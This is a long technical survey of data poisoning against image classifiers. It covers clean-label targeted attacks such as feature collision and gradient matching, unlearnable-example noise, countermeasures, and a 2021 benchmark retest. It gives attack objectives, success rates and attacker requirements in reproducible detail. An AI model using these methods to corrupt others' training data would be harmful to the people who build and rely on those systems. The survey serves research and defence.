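A single poison failed when the victim retrained the whole network rather than only its last layer. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small CIFAR-10 network, using frogs as the base class and planes as targets. Before retraining, the poison and the target had the same representation. But the poison was labeled "frog", so retraining could reduce the network's error by changing the early layers to represent the two images differently. The poison's representation moved back among the frogs, while the target's stayed among the planes. The final layer's decision boundary barely moved, whereas in the dog and fish task it had rotated by 23 degrees on average.

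The attacker can make the two images harder to separate by blending a faint copy of the target into the base, replacing $b$ with $\gamma t + (1-\gamma) b$, before optimising the poison. About 60% of attacks made the network classify the target bird as a dog when they used this watermark at an opacity $\gamma$ of 30% and 50 poisons made from 50 different base images. When the attacks aimed to have a plane classified as a frog, the success rate was 53% for randomly chosen planes and 70% for the 50 planes that the network had classified correctly with the least confidence. The attacks needed the optimisation, the variety of base images and the watermark to succeed.

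Shafahi and colleagues call this end-to-end training because every layer can change, but the network started from parameters trained on clean data. Training from random parameters is harder to attack, and feature collision largely fails against it.

### Surrounding the target

An attacker who does not know the victim's feature extractor can craft the poison so that its features match the target's in several surrogate models, and hope that they also match in the victim's. But each surrogate adds hundreds or thousands of feature values to match. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that the optimisation then often makes parts of the target visible in the poison image. In one of their examples, a fish's tail, or almost a whole fish, appeared in photographs of hooks.

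Their alternative, Convex Polytope, does not need any poison to land exactly on the target. In the two-feature example, suppose the attacker aims at (3, 3) but the victim's feature extractor places the poison at (1.5, 1.5). The widest-margin boundary is then $x = 2.75$, which leaves the target on the fish side. If a second poison misses in the opposite direction and lands at (4.5, 4.5), the target is halfway between two points labelled "dog", so every straight boundary that puts both on the dog side puts the target there too. This works even though both poisons are further from the target than the real fish at (4, 2) is.

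The same holds with more poisons and more features. The region that a linear classifier assigns to one class has no dents, so if it contains all the poisons it also contains every weighted average of them. Zhu and colleagues proved the converse as well: if the target's representation is not such an average, some linear classifier separates it from the poisons. With $k$ poisons $p_j$ and $m$ surrogates with feature extractors $f_i$, the attacker therefore minimises

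$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\bigl\lVert f_i(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j^{(i)} f_i(p_j) \bigr\rVert^2}{\lVert f_i(t) \rVert^2}$$

over both the poisons and the weights $c_j^{(i)}$, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1 for each surrogate. The denominator stops a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum, and a bound ε limits the change to each pixel.

The victim trained a final layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, five of them poisoned, and the attacker tried to get particular frogs classified as ships. The success rate was close to 50% or higher on most of the eight victim architectures, while feature collision against the same surrogates never exceeded 50%. When the victim retrained all the layers, surrounding the target in the last layer's features almost never worked. Zhu and colleagues then surrounded it in the features of several layers at once, which raised the success rate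 above 60% on architectures that were among the surrogates. The attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, which was not a surrogate.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that the optimisation can stop when the target is just inside the region between the poisons, where a slight difference between the surrogates and the victim can put it outside. They fixed every weight at $1/k$, so that the average of the poisons' representations has to match the target's, which places the target near the centre of the region.

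This also removes the slowest part of the calculation. Making five poisons for one target took about 17 GPU-hours with Convex Polytope, and Bullseye Polytope was 11 to 12 times faster. Aghakhani and colleagues report that the average success rate improved by 7.44% when the victim trained only the last layer and by 26.75% when it fine-tuned the whole network.

### Poisoning a network trained from scratch

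A victim who trains from random parameters has no feature extractor for the attacker to study in advance. The features develop during training, and the poisons themselves influence them. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, therefore returned to the two-level problem and approximated the victim's training by looking only two steps ahead:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0), \qquad \theta_2 = \theta_1 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1).$$

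Here $L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the clean and poisoned images together, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The attacker then calculates how each poison's pixels affected $\theta_2$ and changes those pixels to lower $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$, the loss on the target with the label the attacker wants. Two steps are rarely enough to change how the model classifies the target, but small effects at every stage of training can add up.

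Poisons made with a single surrogate were ineffective because they were fitted to that network at one point in its training. Huang and colleagues used 24 surrogates, each at a different stage of training, and restarted each one from new random parameters when it finished training.

With 500 poisoned images, or 1% of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. It could change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255 and also shift the image's colours slightly. The success rate fell most when the poisoned share dropped from 1% to 0.1%, although on one network a single altered dog image was occasionally enough. 500 poisons drawn at random from a set of 5,000 worked better than 500 that Huang and colleagues had crafted together. This helps an attacker who puts images online and cannot control which of them the victim collects.

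**Gradient matching.** MetaPoison takes a lot of compute because each change to the poisons requires a lot of training on the surrogates. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimates that poisoning ImageNet this way would take more than 500 GPU-days. Its own method, gradient matching, takes less than four GPU-hours.

*Witches' Brew* starts from the attack that the clean-label rules forbid, inserting the target image with the wrong label. That image would affect training only through the gradient of its loss, $L_{\text{adv}}$, so the attacker can try to produce the same gradient with other images. These poisons come from the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to the target, and they keep their correct labels. The attacker adjusts them to minimise $1 - \cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ and the summed gradients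 of the training loss on the poisons. Souri and colleagues later used the same expression for backdoors, with patched images in place of the single target.

The reason it works is visible in one training step. If the victim moves its parameters by $-\alpha g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the training loss, then for a small step

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \alpha g) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \alpha \, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \cdot g.$$

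When the two gradients are less than 90 degrees apart, the product on the right is positive, so a training step that fits the victim's own data also moves the target closer to the wrong class. The method compares only the gradients' directions because their lengths vary too much during training to match.

The attacker compares the gradients at one set of parameters, those of a surrogate already trained on clean data, while the victim passes through thousands of others during training. Geiping and colleagues proved that the attacker's loss keeps falling if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough. The method does not guarantee this alignment, so they measured it during training. It stayed positive on average throughout training with the poisons in the data, but turned negative after the first phase with clean data.

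On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a perturbation bound of 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18, a common image network. MetaPoison succeeded 42.5% of the time against the same network. When Geiping and colleagues used the objectives of Bullseye Polytope and feature collision in their own procedure, the success rates were 3.75% and 1.25%. Accuracy on other images fell by about 0.1 percentage points. Gradient matching's high success rate depends on randomly cropping and flipping the poisons while crafting them. Without this step, the victim's own cropping and flipping reduced the rate to 32.5%.

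On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the training set with a bound of 8/255 gave a success rate of 80%. This was the first targeted attack to work on networks trained from scratch on the full dataset. However, the success rate comes from ten targets with one trained victim each, so it means eight successes in ten attempts. The 0.05% is also a large share of a single class. Huang and colleagues had pointed out that each of ImageNet's 1,000 equally sized classes makes up only 0.1% of the data. Since all the poisons come from one class, the attacker must have altered about half of it, compared with a tenth in the CIFAR-10 test. Altering that much of a class would take more access than an ordinary contributor has.

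### What the attacker has to know

The later attacks need less knowledge of the victim's model, but not always less knowledge of its data.

| Attack | Victim's model | Training data | Target image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Exact feature extractor, with its parameters | None | Exact pixels |
| Convex Polytope | None, but several surrogates | Data like those behind the feature extractor | Exact pixels |
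| Bullseye Polytope | None, but several surrogates | Main tests use the extractor's own training set | Exact pixels, or several photographs of the object |
| MetaPoison | Architecture helps but is not essential | Main tests use the victim's clean training set | Exact pixels |
| Gradient matching | Main tests use the same architecture | The images to be poisoned and a surrogate trained on similar data | Exact pixels |

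Poisons that Huang and colleagues made with a ResNet20 network worked more than 70% of the time on two quite different architectures. Poisons made with those architectures worked less often on ResNet20, so the choice of surrogate matters. Gradient matching with a bound of 8/255 succeeded 45% of the time when the surrogate and victim were both ResNet-18, but only 8% when the victim was the older VGG11. Using a mix of six surrogates that included VGG11 raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%.

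Both groups also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a classifier without revealing its architecture or training procedure. MetaPoison succeeded in more than 15% of attempts with 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. With a poisoned ImageNet and a bound of 32/255, Geiping and colleagues made the attacker's label the top prediction in one of five runs and one of the top five predictions in every run. These attacks were black-box only with respect to the model, since the attacker still had the dataset.

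Feature collision needs none of the victim's training data, because everything it uses is in the public pretrained network. Convex Polytope still worked on some unknown architectures when Zhu and colleagues used surrogates that shared no training images with the victim's feature extractor. For gradient matching on ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues removed half of the victim's data at random and trained the surrogate on a different random half. The attack succeeded in four of five runs, and in three of five when they removed 70% of the data for each model. Five runs are too few for a precise rate, but they suggest that similar data can replace an exact copy.

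All five methods depend on the target's pixels in the way Cinà and colleagues noted. Geiping and colleagues motivate their attack with a luggage scanner that should pass one particular bag as safe, but the bag will not lie the same way in every scan. Aghakhani and colleagues addressed this most directly by making the poisons from several photographs of the same object. About half of the attacks then worked on photographs of the object that the attacker had not used, an improvement of more than 16% over poisons made from one photograph. These victims trained only a final layer, so we can't tell from this result how a network trained from scratch would respond.

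### Easy and hard targets

The success rates above are averages, mostly over randomly chosen targets. Shafahi and colleagues had already found that unusual pictures were easier targets, and Huang and colleagues had found that success depended more on the particular target than on the pair of classes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how large these differences are in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* They used gradient matching to try to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 planes classified as each of the nine other classes, and tested every attempt on eight newly trained victim models. The average success rate was 78.94%. But 58.67% of the combinations of plane and class succeeded on all eight victims, and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

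They then looked for ways to predict the difficulty of a target without attacking it. Their main measure, ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA), is the share of correct answers that clean networks give for the target during training:

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (m, n) \text{ for which } f_{m,n}(t) = y_t}{\text{number of networks} \times \text{number of passes}}.$$

Here $f_{m,n}$ is network $m$ after $n$ passes through the data, and $y_t$ is the correct label. Xu and colleagues trained 100 networks for 40 passes each. A picture that nearly all of them classify correctly from early on has an EPA close to 1 and should be hard to poison. A variant, the dominant prediction score, counts the most frequent answer instead of the correct one, so it also works for unlabelled pictures.

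Gradient matching succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 planes with the highest EPA and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the lowest. A plane could be easy to attack even if the final network classified it confidently. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues chose planes with somewhat lower EPA that the final network still classified with 99.99% confidence, and the attack succeeded on them 90.5% of the time. More poison helped only a little against hard targets. On ten of these, raising the poisoned share from 1% to 5% increased the success rate from 63.8% to 72.5%, while the success rate on ten easy targets was still 70% with a share of 0.1%.

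The gap between easy and hard planes is probably somewhat exaggerated. Clean networks often misclassify low-EPA pictures, sometimes as the class the attacker wants. These cases count as successes even though the poison did nothing. Xu and colleagues found 1,135 such cases among 9,000 combinations and excluded them when they tested their finer measures, but they don't report doing so for this comparison. Including them could inflate the 93.83%, but it wouldn't explain why more than half of the attacks on the hardest planes failed.

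EPA is also better at identifying the easiest and hardest targets than at ranking ordinary images. Among 200 random images of planes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, compared with −0.511 for Bullseye Polytope. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 images each, EPA's ranking did not hold. In one test, the attack success rate was 25.0% for the targets predicted to be easiest and 65.6% for those predicted to be hardest. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had not learned these classes well enough for their predictions during training to be informative.

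Two finer measures take account of the class that the attacker wants. The *poisoning distance* δ is the smallest single step, along the gradient for the target with the wrong label, that makes a clean network give the wrong answer:

$$\delta = \min\{ \eta > 0 : f(t;\, \theta_c - \eta \nabla_\theta L(t, y_p)) = y_p \},$$

where $\theta_c$ are the clean parameters and $y_p$ is the attacker's class. For ships, the average δ was 0.119 for the class that was hardest to induce, with a success rate of 67%, and 0.085 for the easiest, with 93%. For horses the order was reversed. The *budget bound* τ is the smallest share of poisoned data that could, according to an earlier theorem, make training settle at the parameters reached by this step. It is useful as an indicator, but an attack might reach the wrong answer through quite different parameters, so τ does not prove that a smaller attack must fail.

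Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should report success on the hardest targets, because security concerns the worst case. That is the right test of an attack's strength, and it matters to an attacker who needs one particular bag to pass. For a defender, though, the worst case is the easiest target. An attacker who would be satisfied with any of a thousand bags will pick one that the classifier is likely to misclassify, so the average success rate understates the danger.

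### What "clean-label" presupposes

The attacks in this section all depend on two properties of images. The first is that pixel values are nearly continuous. A gradient gives the attacker a direction to move each pixel, and the image is still valid after a small move in that direction. Rounding to the 256 brightness levels does little harm. The second is that images have many pixels. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and if a feature adds some of them and subtracts the others, moving each by 8 levels in the right direction changes the feature by 24,576. To get the same effect by changing as few numbers as possible, the attacker would have to move about 96 of them across the full range between black and white.

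The second property is that people overlook small changes. Whoever labels a photograph looks at it briefly, without the original beside it, and judges by the object rather than the exact brightness of each pixel. The attacker can therefore move the image a long way in feature space without changing the label a person gives it. If people noticed every 8-step change in brightness, the same poisons would still mislead the network but would no longer pass inspection.

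The bound ε is a rough proxy for this second property because it limits each pixel separately, whereas what people notice depends on the pattern across pixels. The tail that appeared in the hook pictures was within the bound. A 30% watermark of the target goes well beyond the usual bounds, and Shafahi and colleagues claim only that it is inconspicuous for some targets. The evidence that poisons pass inspection consists mostly of sample pictures rather than tests with professional data labelers.

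A correct label also hides the poison only from human reviewers. A defender who compares each image's label with those of its nearest neighbours, as Dey and Islam did, can find an image labelled "dog" whose neighbours are all fish. Aghakhani and colleagues found that this check could remove all the Bullseye Polytope poisons if the defender discarded 5% of the training data. A fifth of the discarded images were poisons. Gradient matching does not rely on collisions and is harder to filter out. In one CIFAR-10 test by Geiping and colleagues, an outlier filter that discarded 500 images caught 248 poisons, while discarding 500 at random would have caught 200.

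Where either property is missing, "clean-label" needs a new definition. Shafahi and colleagues mention that the labels for malware detectors often come from antivirus programs. An attacker there has to keep the file working and the antivirus verdict unchanged, but the edit doesn't have to look small to a person. StingRay, a targeted attack also applied to malware, has to meet constraints like these.

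### The six questions for attacks on a single image

1. **Who can insert data?** In principle, anyone whose pictures the victim collects. But as Xu and colleagues point out, experiments on targeted attacks usually replace clean training images with altered versions of the same images. This is easier than adding new ones, and an outsider can do it only if the originals are their own or they can edit the source.

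2. **How much?** One image among 1,801 for feature collision with a fixed feature extractor, and about 50 when all layers change. Convex Polytope used five among 500. The attacks on training from scratch typically used 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, or about half of one ImageNet class.

3. **Does the attacker control the labels?** No. The attacker does choose which class to take the base images from, and relies on the victim to label them correctly.

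4. **What does the attacker know of the model and the data?** Feature collision requires the exact feature extractor and no training data. The later attacks replace the extractor with surrogates, which need data similar to the victim's. All of them assume that the attacker has the target image or, for the extended Bullseye Polytope, other photographs of the same object.

5. **What counts as an unnoticeable change?** Usually a bound on each pixel, from 2/255 in one feature-collision test to 32/255 against Cloud AutoML. MetaPoison also permits a small shift in colour, and feature collision against a fully retrained network needs the watermark.

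6. **Does the attacker need access again at test time?** Not to alter anything. But the target has to reach the classifier looking much as it did when the attacker made the poisons, and an attacker who does not control the camera can't ensure that.

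## Unlearnable examples: lowering the accuracy of the whole classifier

A targeted attack has to cause an error on only one image, while an availability attack has to cause errors on images in general, including many that the attacker has never seen. Every clean training example makes this harder. Older availability attacks succeeded on small classifiers by adding bad examples to the training set, but the ones that work on deep networks alter nearly all of it.

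### Flipped labels and optimised points

The simplest availability attack is label flipping, in which the attacker changes only labels. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) traces it to a 2011 paper on SVMs by Biggio and co-authors, in which carefully chosen flips harmed even learners built to be robust. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 labels out of 100, and Cinà and colleagues note that finding the best set is NP-hard, so attackers use approximations. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) proposed one such approximation and a defence that finds and corrects suspicious labels.

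The 2012 attack on SVMs also optimised the added points, and the error grew steadily as Biggio and colleagues added more. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) extended this approach to neural networks. The attacker trains the model for a limited number of steps, then reverses them one at a time, adding up the poisoned point's influence on each. Because the steps can be recalculated in reverse, the attacker does not have to store every intermediate version of the model.

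The method was tested on spam emails, described by the presence or absence of 54 words, and on ransomware, described by 400 yes-or-no features of a program's behaviour. On spam, poisoning 15% of the training data raised two linear classifiers' error to as much as 30% and a small neural network's to 25%. On handwritten digits, poisoning just under 6% of the training data almost doubled a linear classifier's error.

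The attack was much weaker against a deep network. Muñoz-González and colleagues added 10 optimised points to 1,000 digit images and trained a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters on them. Its error hardly rose, whereas the same number of points raised a linear classifier's error from 2% to 4.3%. Points optimised for the linear classifier had no effect on the deep network. This was a small proof of concept with a poisoning rate below 1%, so it doesn't show that deep networks resist larger shares of poisoned data.

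Poisoning a larger share of the data takes a lot of computation, however, because each adjustment to a point requires another partial training run, and 15% of CIFAR-10 would mean optimising 7,500 images. The backdoor attacks needed far fewer poisoned images because they add a rule for inputs that the clean data do not cover, whereas an availability attack has to change answers that the clean data directly support.

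### Noise that leaves nothing to learn

Hanxun Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, took a different approach (this is not the Huang of MetaPoison). They kept all the labels correct and added faint noise to every training image. A network changes during training only as long as it makes errors on its training data, so they looked for noise that removes the errors before the network has learned what the pictures show. This *error-minimising noise* comes from

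$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\bigl(F(x_i + \delta_i; \theta),\, y_i\bigr),$$

where $F$ is the whole classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $\delta_i$ is the noise on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. The method alternates between training a surrogate model on the noisy images and adjusting the noise to lower the surrogate's loss further.

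In the usual two-level problem, the attacker tries to raise a loss while the victim lowers one. Here both minimise the same training loss, which makes the calculation much easier. The harm arises because the test images, which are not part of the formula, do not contain the noise.

Faint noise can outweigh a picture's content, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that every cat picture in CIFAR-10 gets the same random pattern, which raises half of its 3,072 pixel values by 8 steps and lowers the other half by 8. If a detector sums the first half and subtracts the second, the pattern adds 24,576 to its score. The cat's bright and dark areas fall on both halves and largely cancel out. If pixel values typically differ from their average by 60 steps, the cat contributes only about $60 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 3{,}300$, positive or negative. The noise is therefore a much easier clue to the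 label than the cat is.

Real error-minimising noise can also differ from image to image. This is safer for the attacker, because a victim can average the images in a class to recover a pattern they all share.

### Adversarial examples as poisons

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, did nearly the opposite. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a finished model misclassifies it, and people normally use it for evasion. Fowl and colleagues put such images in the training data under their original, correct labels. The attacker trains a model on clean data, keeps its parameters $\theta^\star$ fixed, and solves

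$$\max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\bigl(F(x_i + \delta_i; \theta^\star),\, y_i\bigr).$$

In a variant, the attacker instead steers all images of one class towards the same wrong class, for example all dogs towards cats.

Hanxun Huang and colleagues found that adversarial examples did not work as poisons, but other experiments found that they did. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) attributes the disagreement to the amount of optimisation, since the unsuccessful images were optimised for 20 steps and the successful ones for 250.

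Fowl and colleagues compared several methods on CIFAR-10 by altering every training image by at most 8/255 per pixel and training a ResNet-18 from scratch:

| Change to the training images | Accuracy on clean test images |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| Gradient matching, adapted to lower general accuracy | 53.67% |
| DeepConfuse (noise from a specially trained network) | 31.10% |
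| Error-minimising noise | 19.85% |
| Adversarial examples | 6.25% |

A network trained on the adversarial examples reaches 6.25% accuracy, below the 10% expected from random guessing, because it learns real features but associates them with the wrong classes. A dog image altered towards "cat" contains features that networks use to recognise cats, but it is still labelled "dog". The new network therefore learns to associate those features with dogs, and it classifies clean cats as dogs. Fowl and colleagues confirmed this by giving the altered images the labels that the attacker's model assigned to them, which raised accuracy to 75.69%.

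Steering each class towards a particular wrong class mattered more on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The general version reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, and the steered version to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the general version pushes most images towards a few classes, and that the network ignores such common features.

### When some of the images stay clean

All of these accuracies depend on the attacker altering every training image. When Fowl and colleagues left 10% of CIFAR-10 clean, accuracy rose to 85.34%. With half of the images clean, it was 92.20%, about two percentage points below normal. The noise does not help to classify the clean images, so the network has to learn their content, and what it learns carries over to the test images.

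The attack therefore fails to ruin a classifier once even a modest share of the victim's training data is clean. Cinà and colleagues call control over most of the training data a very demanding assumption and consider it an open question whether practical availability attacks can seriously harm deep networks.

An attacker may still achieve the weaker goal of making the altered images useless to the victim. Training on only the clean half of CIFAR-10 gave 92.48% accuracy, so adding the altered half did not help the victim. When only 10% of the images were clean, training on those alone gave 82.30%, so adding the altered images helped a little. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports a newer kind of noise that leaves accuracy slightly below what the clean images alone give when 10%, 20% or 30% of the images carry it.

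Fowl and colleagues tested a face recognition setting, introduced by Hanxun Huang and colleagues, in which an attacker alters all the pictures of a few people and leaves everyone else's clean. Accuracy on those few people fell from 86% to 16% with error-minimising noise and to 8% with adversarial examples. The effect depends on the share of each person's pictures that is altered, so someone with years of unaltered photographs already online is in a much worse position than the people in this test.

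### The data owner as attacker

Hanxun Huang and colleagues intended their method for people who don't want companies to train on their photographs. On their project page, they suggest using a public dataset to prepare noise for each category of image. Users could then add the noise for the matching category before posting a picture. Fowl and colleagues also had social media companies in mind, which could alter users' pictures before displaying them to protect privacy and keep competitors from using the data.

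This reverses the usual roles. The "attacker" owns the data, the "victim" is someone who scrapes it without permission, and a "defence" is a way to defeat the owner's protection. It is also more plausible here that the attacker controls all the data, at least when the attacker is a platform that serves every image itself. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) acknowledges that a saboteur could use the same noise.

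However, the data owner has to protect the images before publishing them, and can't change the copies that others have saved. A scraper can keep those copies until a better countermeasure appears. The protection therefore has to hold against every later training run, whereas a backdoor attacker needs to succeed against only one.

### Victims who learn without labels

One way around the noise is contrastive learning, in which the network receives two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each picture and learns to give them similar representations, while keeping those of different pictures apart. The victim needs labels only to train a final layer on the finished representations. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2023) reported that this method extracts useful features from images with error-minimising noise.

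*Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (Liu, Backes and Zhang, 2023) measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with six learning methods: ordinary supervised learning, a contrastive method that uses labels, and four that do not use labels. The table gives the accuracy for supervised learning, for SimCLR (one of the four), and for whichever of the six did best.

| Noise on all training images | Supervised | SimCLR | Best of six |
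|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.59% | 91.18% | 94.75% |
| Error-minimising | 18.47% | 88.81% | 89.34% |
| Adversarial | 6.94% | 75.33% | 76.66% |
| Made against SimCLR | 93.80% | 38.70% | 94.21% |
| Transferable poisoning | 37.34% | 35.43% | 41.72% |

Noise that identifies the class makes the label easy to predict, but it probably does little to help match two versions of one picture among many others of the same class. Conversely, noise made against SimCLR barely affects supervised learning.

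Liu and colleagues' own method, transferable poisoning, alternates between contrastive and supervised learning, each time training a shared surrogate and adjusting the noise to lower the loss. The noise harms supervised learning less than the specialised kinds do, but no learning method in the test exceeded 41.72% accuracy, compared with 48.61% under the best rival attack. The gap was much larger on TinyImageNet, at 4.57% against 27.95%. Transferable poisoning also depends on poisoning every image, and accuracy rises sharply as soon as some are clean.

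The effect also depends on whether the network is pretrained. *When Priors Backfire* addresses the vulnerability of unlearnable examples to pretraining. A network that can already recognise objects has less need to rely on the noise.

### Adversarial training and compression

Adversarial training is the best-documented countermeasure. At each step, the victim changes the training images within a small bound to increase the network's error, and trains on the results. The network learns to give the same answer for every image within that bound of a training image. If the bound is at least as large as the owner's noise, these images include the clean original, so the network learns to classify it correctly too.

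Fowl and colleagues found that adversarial training restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 83.01% against their steered adversarial examples. Blurring the images gave only 11.94%, and adding random noise gave 6.55%. But adversarial training takes a lot of compute and lowers accuracy even on clean data. They cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91% for an ImageNet network, and a loss that large might make the scraped images not worth using.

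*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responded by including the victim's changes in the objective:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{\lVert \sigma_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_a} \mathcal{L}\bigl(F(x_i + \delta_i + \sigma_i; \theta),\, y_i\bigr).$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the change that adversarial training makes, and the owner looks for noise that keeps the loss low despite this change. If $\epsilon_a$ is as large as $\epsilon$, the victim can choose $\sigma_i = -\delta_i$ and cancel the noise completely. The owner therefore needs a larger bound than the victim's, and larger noise is easier to see.

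Compressing the images takes less computation. *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, a 2023 paper cited by *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025), proposes it as a countermeasure to this kind of noise. Formats such as JPEG save space by discarding fine detail that people barely notice, which is where the owner hides the noise. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, which proposes a new kind of noise, concedes that its method performs less well against the strongest countermeasures, although these also moderately reduce accuracy on clean data.

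### Beyond still photographs

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) cites versions of unlearnable examples for 3D point clouds, for image segmentation (which labels each pixel) and for object tracking in video. These are still visual data, but a point cloud is a list of positions in space and has no brightness values to adjust. One of the cited papers instead transforms all the objects of a class, so the limit on each pixel has to be replaced by another definition of an acceptable change.

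Text is a harder case because a word can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be shifted by 8/255. An owner would have to replace or insert whole words, which a reader can see. The spam and ransomware attacks of Muñoz-González and colleagues avoided this problem because, unlike unlearnable images, they started from copies of training examples with flipped labels and did not require the changes to be invisible. With these looser assumptions, they needed only a minority of the training data.

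### The six questions for attacks on the whole classifier

1. **Who can insert data?** For the older attacks, an outsider who contributes examples. For unlearnable images, usually the person or platform that publishes the pictures in the first place.

2. **How much?** From about 1% to 15% of the training data in the successful tests of optimised points on small classifiers. Unlearnable examples need all or nearly all of the training images, or all the pictures of each person they are meant to protect.

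3. **Does the attacker control the labels?** Yes in label flipping and in the attacks with optimised points. Unlearnable examples keep correct labels, but most methods need to know which classes the victim will use, and an owner may have to guess.

4. **What does the attacker know of the model and the data?** The 2012 and 2017 attacks mostly assume the training data and often the learning algorithm. Unlearnable examples work across network architectures, but they need the images themselves and a surrogate, and most of them fail if the victim switches to contrastive learning.

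5. **What counts as an unnoticeable change?** Usually 8/255 per pixel for unlearnable images. The older attacks set no such limit.

6. **Does the attacker need access again at test time?** No. The attack works because test images arrive without the noise.

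## The 2021 benchmark that retested the image attacks

The success rates reported for these attacks are hard to compare, because each team of inventors chose its own network, dataset size and training procedure. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* noted in 2020 that the field lacked controlled comparisons. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) carried out such a comparison for attacks on image classifiers in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, partly in response to a survey of 28 organisations, which feared poisoning more than other attacks on machine learning. The team was unlikely to be hostile to the attacks, since one member, Tom Goldstein, had helped to develop feature collision, Convex Polytope and gradient matching.

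In the first version of the paper, which had the same title, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2020) wrote that the attacks' impressive results were largely artifacts of inconsistent experiments and that the attacks fail in realistic settings. In the published version, they added two stronger attacks and claimed only that existing methods may not carry over to realistic settings.

### Four attacks in their original settings

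Schwarzschild and colleagues chose two targeted attacks, feature collision and Convex Polytope. They also chose two backdoor attacks that keep the correct labels, the clean-label backdoor of Turner and colleagues and the hidden-trigger backdoor of Saha and colleagues. They first reproduced each attack in a setting close to one of its original ones.

- **Feature collision** used 50 poisons with a faint watermark of the target. The victim was a variant of AlexNet, an older image network, already trained on CIFAR-10. It then trained for 20 more passes on the same data with the poisons inserted.
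- **Convex Polytope** used five poisons among 500 images. The victim trained only the last layer of a ResNet-18.
- **The clean-label backdoor** used 500 poisons with a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner. The victim trained a narrow version of ResNet from scratch.
- **The hidden-trigger backdoor** used 800 poisons and a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. The victim trained the last layer of another AlexNet variant on all of CIFAR-10.

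Each success rate is an average over 100 trials, so its standard error is at most 5 percentage points. Each trial used a random choice of one of ten trained networks, a target image, a base class and the base images. Zhu and colleagues had run 50 trials per experiment, and Saha and colleagues had run only ten on CIFAR-10.

Choosing the classes at random did not by itself make the attacks less successful. Feature collision succeeded 92% of the time with random classes, compared with 80% when the targets were planes and the bases were frogs, the pair that Shafahi and colleagues had mostly used. Convex Polytope succeeded 88% of the time with random classes and 83% with the original pair.

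### Changing one component at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed one component of each experiment and measured the success rate again:

| Setting | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Data augmentation, SGD optimiser | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | Already used | 80% | 18% |
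| Bound of 8/255 per pixel | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| ResNet-18 pretrained on other data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's architecture unknown | 4% | 16% | Already unknown | 2% |
| Target image flipped | 7% | 40% | Not tested | Not tested |

**Data augmentation** means randomly flipping and cropping the training images, which almost everyone who trains image networks does. It makes the network less dependent on the exact position and value of each pixel, which the poisons rely on. It also makes the network more accurate, so the original experiments, which trained without it, had attacked networks that few people would choose to deploy. With augmentation, accuracy on clean test images rose from 74% to between 82% and 86% for the AlexNet variant, and from 87% to 95% for ResNet-18.

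The 2021 retest was harsher on the clean-label backdoor than it appears, because it kept the patch in one corner of the image. Turner and colleagues had put the patch in all four corners to counter data augmentation.

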